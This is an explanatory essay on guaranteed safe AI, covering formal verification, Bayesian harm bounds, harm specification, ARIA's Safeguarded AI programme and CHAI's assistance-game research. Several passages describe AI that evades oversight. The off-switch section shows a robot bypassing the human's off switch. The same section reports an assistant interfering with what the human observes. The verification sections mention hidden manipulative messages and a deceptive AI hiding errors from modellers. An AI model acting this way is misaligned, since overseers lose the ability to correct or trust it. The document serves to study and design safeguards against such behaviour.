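Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before operating. The 2024 paper includes a similar example, in which an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. The paper concedes in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data.

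Dickson argued that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

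Ammann thinks a much smaller calculation would be enough. To infect someone, a virus has to enter a cell. A verifier could compare each protein encoded by the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. If no pair would, the virus cannot infect humans. This check would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. The check also covers only viral infection. The example in the 2024 paper includes toxic substances, which need not come from a virus, and Dickson mentions inserting a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

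Omohundro's answer to Hatfield-Dodds was to keep biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is much more realistic to prove, although the 2023 paper had also called for design software that would produce only molecules "provably safe for humans". The board would now have to judge which sequences are safe. If it approves a dangerous one, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid. Researchers also can't make anything new until the board has considered it. A list of forbidden pathogens, which the 2024 paper also suggests, would be less restrictive but would miss new ones.

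Even ordinary screening lacks a firm legal basis in the United States. In June 2026, the heads of large AI companies and others signed *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. One signatory hoped it would encourage Congress to act.

### Bounding harm when nobody knows the right model

If scientists have several plausible theories, a verifier can consider all of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how to do this without giving far-fetched theories too much influence. Their method starts with a set of theories, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as data arrive. When an AI system proposes an action, each theory predicts the chance that the action will cause harm. The method multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm, picks the theory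 with the largest product, and uses that theory's prediction as the risk estimate.

The following numbers are invented.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 10% | 0.025 |
| C | 0.05 | 40% | 0.020 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the estimate is its prediction of 10 per cent. The average of the predictions, weighted by probability, would be 5.2 per cent. An operator who blocks any action with a risk above 8 per cent would block this one using the estimate, but would allow it using the average.

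Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough independent observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm. As data accumulate, the true theory almost surely becomes the most probable one and remains so. Any theory with a larger product must then predict a higher chance of harm than the true theory does, because its own probability is lower. If theory C in the table were true, the real risk would be 40 per cent and the estimate would still be too low. The theorem guarantees that enough data will correct this, but it doesn't give the number of observations needed. A second result in the paper doesn't require independent observations, but its bound holds only with a chosen probability.

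Both results assume that the true theory is in the set and has a prior probability above zero. The theories must be countable, meaning that they can be numbered one by one, and harm must be a yes-or-no event. The computer also has to calculate the probabilities well enough, which is very difficult for realistic sets of theories. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes its experiments as toy settings where exact calculation is possible.

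The most demanding assumption is that the set of theories includes the true one. If it doesn't, the probabilities settle on the theories that fit the data best overall, and these may still underestimate a rare disaster. An unsigned forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the reasoning is circular, because checking that the set contains the right theory is the same as checking that the world model is adequate. That goes slightly too far. The method does make the modeller's job easier, because including one good theory among thousands is easier than identifying it in advance. But it can't protect against something that none of the theories describes.

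### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not settle which outcomes count as harm. Developers often use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The 2024 paper acknowledges that this is a serious problem for guaranteed safe AI, because a powerful planner may find cases where the proxy doesn't match real harm.

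The paper's example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what harm is.

Learning the specification from human behaviour has its own limits. Most kinds of data fit more than one set of preferences, and collecting more of the same data doesn't always help. A driver who always slows down near a school may care about the children or only about avoiding a fine. If the road has a speed camera, even a million more observations there wouldn't show which, but the difference would matter if the camera broke, because a driver who cared only about the fine might stop slowing down. Learning methods are also sensitive to assumptions about how people's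 choices reflect what they want. The paper acknowledges that many of these problems apply to assistance games too.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply in part by requiring a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. This helps with a simple limit, such as a maximum pressure, but it helps less when the system's main task gives it a reason to operate at the edge of what the specification allows, because any mistake in drawing that boundary then matters. Ammann adds that narrow AI tools could search for surprising consequences of a draft specification before anyone relies on it, and that people can inspect and criticise a written specification.

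A bet about a lock shows how hard specification can be even for a simple object. Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested designing a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds bet Goldhaber $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would do it by the end of 2026. The terms required a formally verified design with at least a thousand possible keys, and at least three physical copies for experts to try to pick. One commenter asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker could learn nothing about the right key by probing. This is a good answer because the designer no longer has to list every possible tool. But Goldhaber later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10 per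 cent, because no relevant project had started.

A verified answer might also contain something that the specification doesn't mention, such as a hidden message that manipulates its reader. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system can then choose only between giving the answer and declining, which conveys at most one bit. Few engineering problems have a single acceptable solution, so she would also allow a limited choice. With 1,024 acceptable designs, for example, the system's choice among them could convey up to 10 bits. This limits hidden messages well, but it doesn't help if the only correct answer is harmful in a way that the specification missed.

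### The cost of proofs

Progress has been greatest in reducing the work of finding proofs. Almost no software project had the resources for as much proof work as the seL4 kernel required. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in mid-2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years. That forecast has held up well. By late 2026, AI systems were solving long-standing open problems in mathematics and writing proofs that a computer could check.

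AI-written verified software has also improved quickly. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. He also reported that "vericoding", in which an AI system writes code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification; 44 per cent in Rust, which is widely used for systems software; and 27 per cent in Lean, which is used mainly for mathematical proofs. His team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

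These advances do little for the verification of large neural networks themselves. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for formal tools. One common method tracks the range of values that each calculation could produce, but the ranges can grow until they are useless. In Omohundro's example, x lies between 0 and 1, and a basic version of the method concludes that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Better methods exist, but he agreed that bounding the behaviour of large networks might not be fruitful. Like Ammann, he would verify what the network produces instead of its weights.

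Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve the problems of modelling the world and specifying harm, because a prover takes the model and the specification as given. A short program can check a proof, but people have to check a world model by comparing it with evidence, and a deceptive AI system could put an error where they are unlikely to look. Ammann therefore wants AI to assist human modellers without replacing them, so human attention will limit the speed of this part of the work.

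### Time and competition

Dickson thought AI would help with modelling only once it was superintelligent, by which time the danger would already have arrived. He argued that human experts had spent millions of hours on these problems, so adding more workers at the same level would not greatly speed up progress. The speed of AI progress in mathematics gives reason to doubt this, though mathematicians can check a result without running experiments, and biologists usually can't. Goldhaber and Omohundro hoped that in 2025 a model for generating verified software would spread widely and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. AI provers arrived roughly on schedule, but the vulnerabilities remained. Companies and governments have to act to replace old systems, and Omohundro himself suspected that they would wait until AI had caused disasters.

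Developers may also prefer systems without guarantees because they perform better. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay expected Omohundro's approach to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if developers had to use it for every potentially dangerous application. Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* gives some theoretical support for a trade-off. It shows that, under strict definitions, a system that people can trust never to make a false claim cannot always match human ability. The paper's definition of human-level reasoning requires the system to match people every time, so the theorem doesn't show how large the loss would be in practice.

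"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) replies that developers can spread the cost of verification over many systems. They have to repeat thorough testing for each new AI system, but they can reuse a specification, a world model and verification tools. Suppose that building these costs 100 units and verifying each system then costs 1, while testing costs 10 per system. Verification becomes cheaper overall with the twelfth system, at 112 units against 120. This works best when successive systems do the same job, such as controlling the same type of power station. A general-purpose system needs new models whenever it moves into a new area, so developers incur the initial cost again each time.

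Sharing the cost also doesn't compensate for lost performance. A verifier that rejects every action it can't prove safe will reject some profitable ones, and a competitor without a verifier can take them. The authors argue more convincingly that certificates could help competitors agree on common rules, because each could check the others' compliance without having to trust them. Such an agreement could remove the advantage of going without a guarantee, provided every important competitor joins and the certificates apply to the machines in use.

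## ARIA's programme and the Berkeley work, 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple had started planning a programme to build guaranteed safe systems before the May 2024 paper came out. He worked for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA. ARIA backed the programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Dalrymple first published the original plan in February 2024, in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024).

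### The gatekeeper

The plan centred on a gatekeeper, a mechanism that lets an AI system's output take effect only when it comes with a checked safety guarantee. The workflow starts with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models available, and adapts copies of it for different jobs:

1. Some copies help experts build a world model. They extract equations from scientific papers and measurements from spreadsheets, and people review every change, as programmers review changes to code.
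2. The people whom the system will affect discuss which risks they accept, and AI helps turn their decisions into a safety specification.
3. Another copy learns to do the actual job, such as balancing a power grid. Its training favours controllers that are easy to verify.
4. A further copy searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification under every starting condition the world model allows.
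5. A small, formally verified program checks the proof certificate. If the controller fails, any counterexamples go back into its training.
6. If the proof is valid, people decide whether to deploy the controller. A monitor then compares incoming data with the world model.

Dalrymple wanted the AI that helps write the world model to be limited to roughly human ability, so that people could follow its work. The controller and the proof search could be far more capable, because nobody would have to trust them.

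Under one of his sample specifications, a controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid model contains 100,000 equally likely scenarios and that at most one person is harmed in each. Power cuts harm someone in 30 scenarios if the controller does nothing, and in 12 if it acts. If 8 of those 12 people would have been harmed anyway, the controller causes new harm in 4 scenarios, or 0.4 in 10,000, and passes. If all 12 would have been safe, the figure is 1.2 in 10,000 and the controller fails, even though it cuts the number of victims by more than half. A controller that never did anything would always pass, so the experts also have to specify what counts as success at the task.

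### Three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas (TAs) and designed each one to answer an objection.

| Original area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications, with a proof checker |
| TA2, Machine Learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete | A certified controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
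| TA3, Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation using one in its daily operations |

TA1 was to produce a common language so that models from different fields could work together. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for electricity in a grid model. TA1's work would be open source. TA2 would take place in a secure institution with strict confidentiality, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also help people who wanted to misuse it.

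The programme was supposed to end with a working example in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks. Like Ammann, Dalrymple wanted fields that are well understood and not chaotic. He also wanted existing methods to compare against, and an example whose full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

He hoped that such an example would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Under the assumptions of a simplified game-theoretic model, rivals could agree to this and have no reason to break the agreement. Safeguarded AI would have to reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years, and meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A successful grid controller would provide some evidence about the economic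 value, but very little about how long it would take to reduce the danger or whether rivals would trust each other in the meantime.

### What ARIA funded

Yoshua Bengio joined the programme as scientific director in August 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists 22 theory projects, many of them on the mathematics of describing uncertain systems and combining those descriptions. ARIA also funded six teams to study how the technology should fit into society. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, works on combining different people's preferences about safety.

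Other teams began work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project to use PRISM, an existing verification tool, to provide quantitative guarantees for AI that analyses business processes.

ARIA has published more about the results of SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. This roughly matches the first phase as Dalrymple had planned it, with teams finding out what users needed and drafting models by hand. But in December 2026 HASH was still working with industrial partners to build and test products, and ARIA had not reported a certified controller in use.

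### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA planned to award £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, it cancelled the award.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the skills the programme needed would soon be available without its help. He told colleagues that he would probably not select any of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

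He was largely right about general skills such as writing proofs, which have since improved very quickly. But the £18 million was also meant to pay for two things that better frontier models don't automatically provide: methods of training controllers that are easy to verify, and an institution with strong security and a board to decide what to release.

In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of TA3, which would have funded applications in physical systems. The aim had been to show that companies could offer powerful AI through verified applications instead of a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk "dual-use" AI, which can be used for good or harm, might not become openly available. Existing projects would continue to their planned end, and a few might receive extensions.

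ARIA considered an assumption about how companies would release AI to have been falsified, and it stopped before running the larger trials that could have tested guarantees for physical systems. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that such guarantees don't work.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as programme director in spring 2026, and he became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presented the handover as normal for an agency that appoints directors for about three years. ARIA still listed Ammann as director in mid-October. By 2 December, it had removed her from its team list and listed no other director, but the announcement of her appointment was still on the same page. It is unclear who directs the programme now.

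### The turn to verified software

Ammann wrote the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which came out in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to TA1, now called Tooling, and renumbers Applications as TA2. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

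The tools are designed for many AI agents working in parallel. Ammann wants a shared database in which an agent can store a claim only if it supplies a proof, so that every stored theorem is true as long as the checker and its axioms are sound. People would mainly audit specifications and assumptions, where a mistake could make a valid proof worthless. Dalrymple had also suggested that frontier AI companies could use the tools to train their next models, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

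The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites as a precedent HACMS, a DARPA programme that put formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, into military systems. Attackers hired to find weaknesses repeatedly tried to break these components, including on a manned helicopter, and failed. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

HACMS is good evidence that verification can protect a real machine from hackers. It is much weaker evidence for the original gatekeeper, because it didn't require a proof that an AI system's decisions would be safe. Verification also remained costly, though Ammann expects AI to reduce the cost. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which makes ARIA's case for the new work, gives an encouraging example. A team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a very widely used compression library, into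 the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This property is valuable, and stating it doesn't require a model of the outside world. But it is only part of what users want, since a program that left every file unchanged would also have it.

ARIA opened its call for cybersecurity proposals in May 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), awards are £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each "blue team", which builds verified software, and £2 million to £3 million for a "red team", which attacks it. The blue teams must state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they intend to resist. ARIA requires them to work in eight-week cycles, and the red team tests each verified system.

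Later in the year, ARIA announced eight projects with total funding of £22 million. They cover software and hardware, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further round closed on 31 October, and Innovate UK Business Connect said applicants would be told the result on 30 November. The eight projects are too new to show whether AI can make this kind of proof affordable for large systems.

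The programme has kept much of the technical core of the framework that Dalrymple and Skalse drafted in 2024, including explicit models, specifications that can contain probabilities, Knightian uncertainty, and certificates that a small program can check. It has given up its own machine-learning institution, the planned second phase of physical applications, and the expectation that a gatekeeper would soon become the agreed way to deploy powerful AI. Power grids and medical devices remain on Ammann's list for later.

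The new plan is easier to carry out, partly because a model of a computer and its attackers is much smaller than a model of society. It can do some good even if no AI company cooperates, since verified software is harder for any AI system to break into. But most of the plan's guarantees will cover software that AI writes or attacks, and won't limit what a general-purpose AI system can do to people by other means.

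### CHAI's tests of assistance games

At Berkeley, CHAI continued to study whether a machine that is uncertain about human preferences would behave well. The original off-switch theorem assumed that the human knows what the robot's action is worth. Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The human and the robot still want the same thing, but each may know something the other doesn't. The paper proves that a robot assisting even a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding the off switch.

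An invented example shows why. A robot wants to restart a server. Only the robot knows whether a backup is running, and only the human knows whether customers are using the server. The four cases are equally likely, and the restart has these values:

| | No customers | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Backup running | +10 | +5 |
| No backup | +10 | −20 |

If the robot always asks first, the human allows the restart when there are no customers. When there are customers, the restart's average value is −7.5, so she blocks it. The expected value of always asking is 5. The robot can raise this to 6.25 by restarting at once when a backup is running and asking only when there is none. The human then knows that a request means there is no backup, so she blocks only the restart worth −20.

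She is better off on average, but only if the robot is right about the backup. When it bypasses her, she can't tell whether it knows better or is mistaken. If it could tell her about the backup, it could always ask and still achieve 6.25. But Garber and colleagues also proved that limited communication can make a robot defer less often, even though it never lowers the expected value the two can achieve together. Designers therefore can't assume that a more helpful system will be easier to switch off.

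In a related paper, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, again including Russell, proved that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human can see, even when the human also acts optimally. Together, the two papers show that a shared objective doesn't guarantee obedience or openness when the human and the assistant have different information.

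Other research at CHAI tested whether assistance games could work outside very small examples. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. The assistant doesn't know which house the person has in mind and has to work it out from what they build. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so no computer could store a separate probability for each.

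The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues added predictions of the human's next actions and of the rewards, so the assistant can plan without knowing the goal. In simulation, the assistant did better than those trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, which learns from reward without planning ahead. In a study with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

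This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants in a fairly complicated setting, but it does not guarantee how a deployed system will behave. The assistant relies on a learned model of human behaviour and on approximate predictions of what the person wants, and nobody has proved a limit on the errors in either. A misplaced block in Minecraft is also easy to notice and correct, unlike many mistakes in medicine or finance.

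### Russell's later position

Russell's policy proposals have come to depend less on solving the whole problem of human preferences. In *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?* (2024), he contrasted trying to make a system safe after building it with designing it to be safe from the start. He has also argued for "red lines", specific things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross these lines.

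Some red lines are fairly easy to define in terms of what happens on a computer. Current verification methods still cannot show that a large neural network will never cross one, so requiring high confidence could keep many existing systems off the market. Russell accepts that consequence, as he did in his Senate testimony.

In October 2026 he said that perfect alignment, a complete match between an AI system's aims and people's, is unattainable. This is compatible with assistance games, in which the machine never has to know human preferences completely. But it counts against any plan to let powerful AI act freely once developers believe they have aligned it.

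In November 2026 Russell proposed security locks in chips, returning to his earlier idea that hardware should block unauthorised programs. If the chips resist tampering, such a lock could enforce a red line even against a developer who wanted to ignore it. The added safety depends on whether the chip checks only for a signature or for a proof of safety. A proof would require the models and specifications that ARIA's teams are still learning to build.
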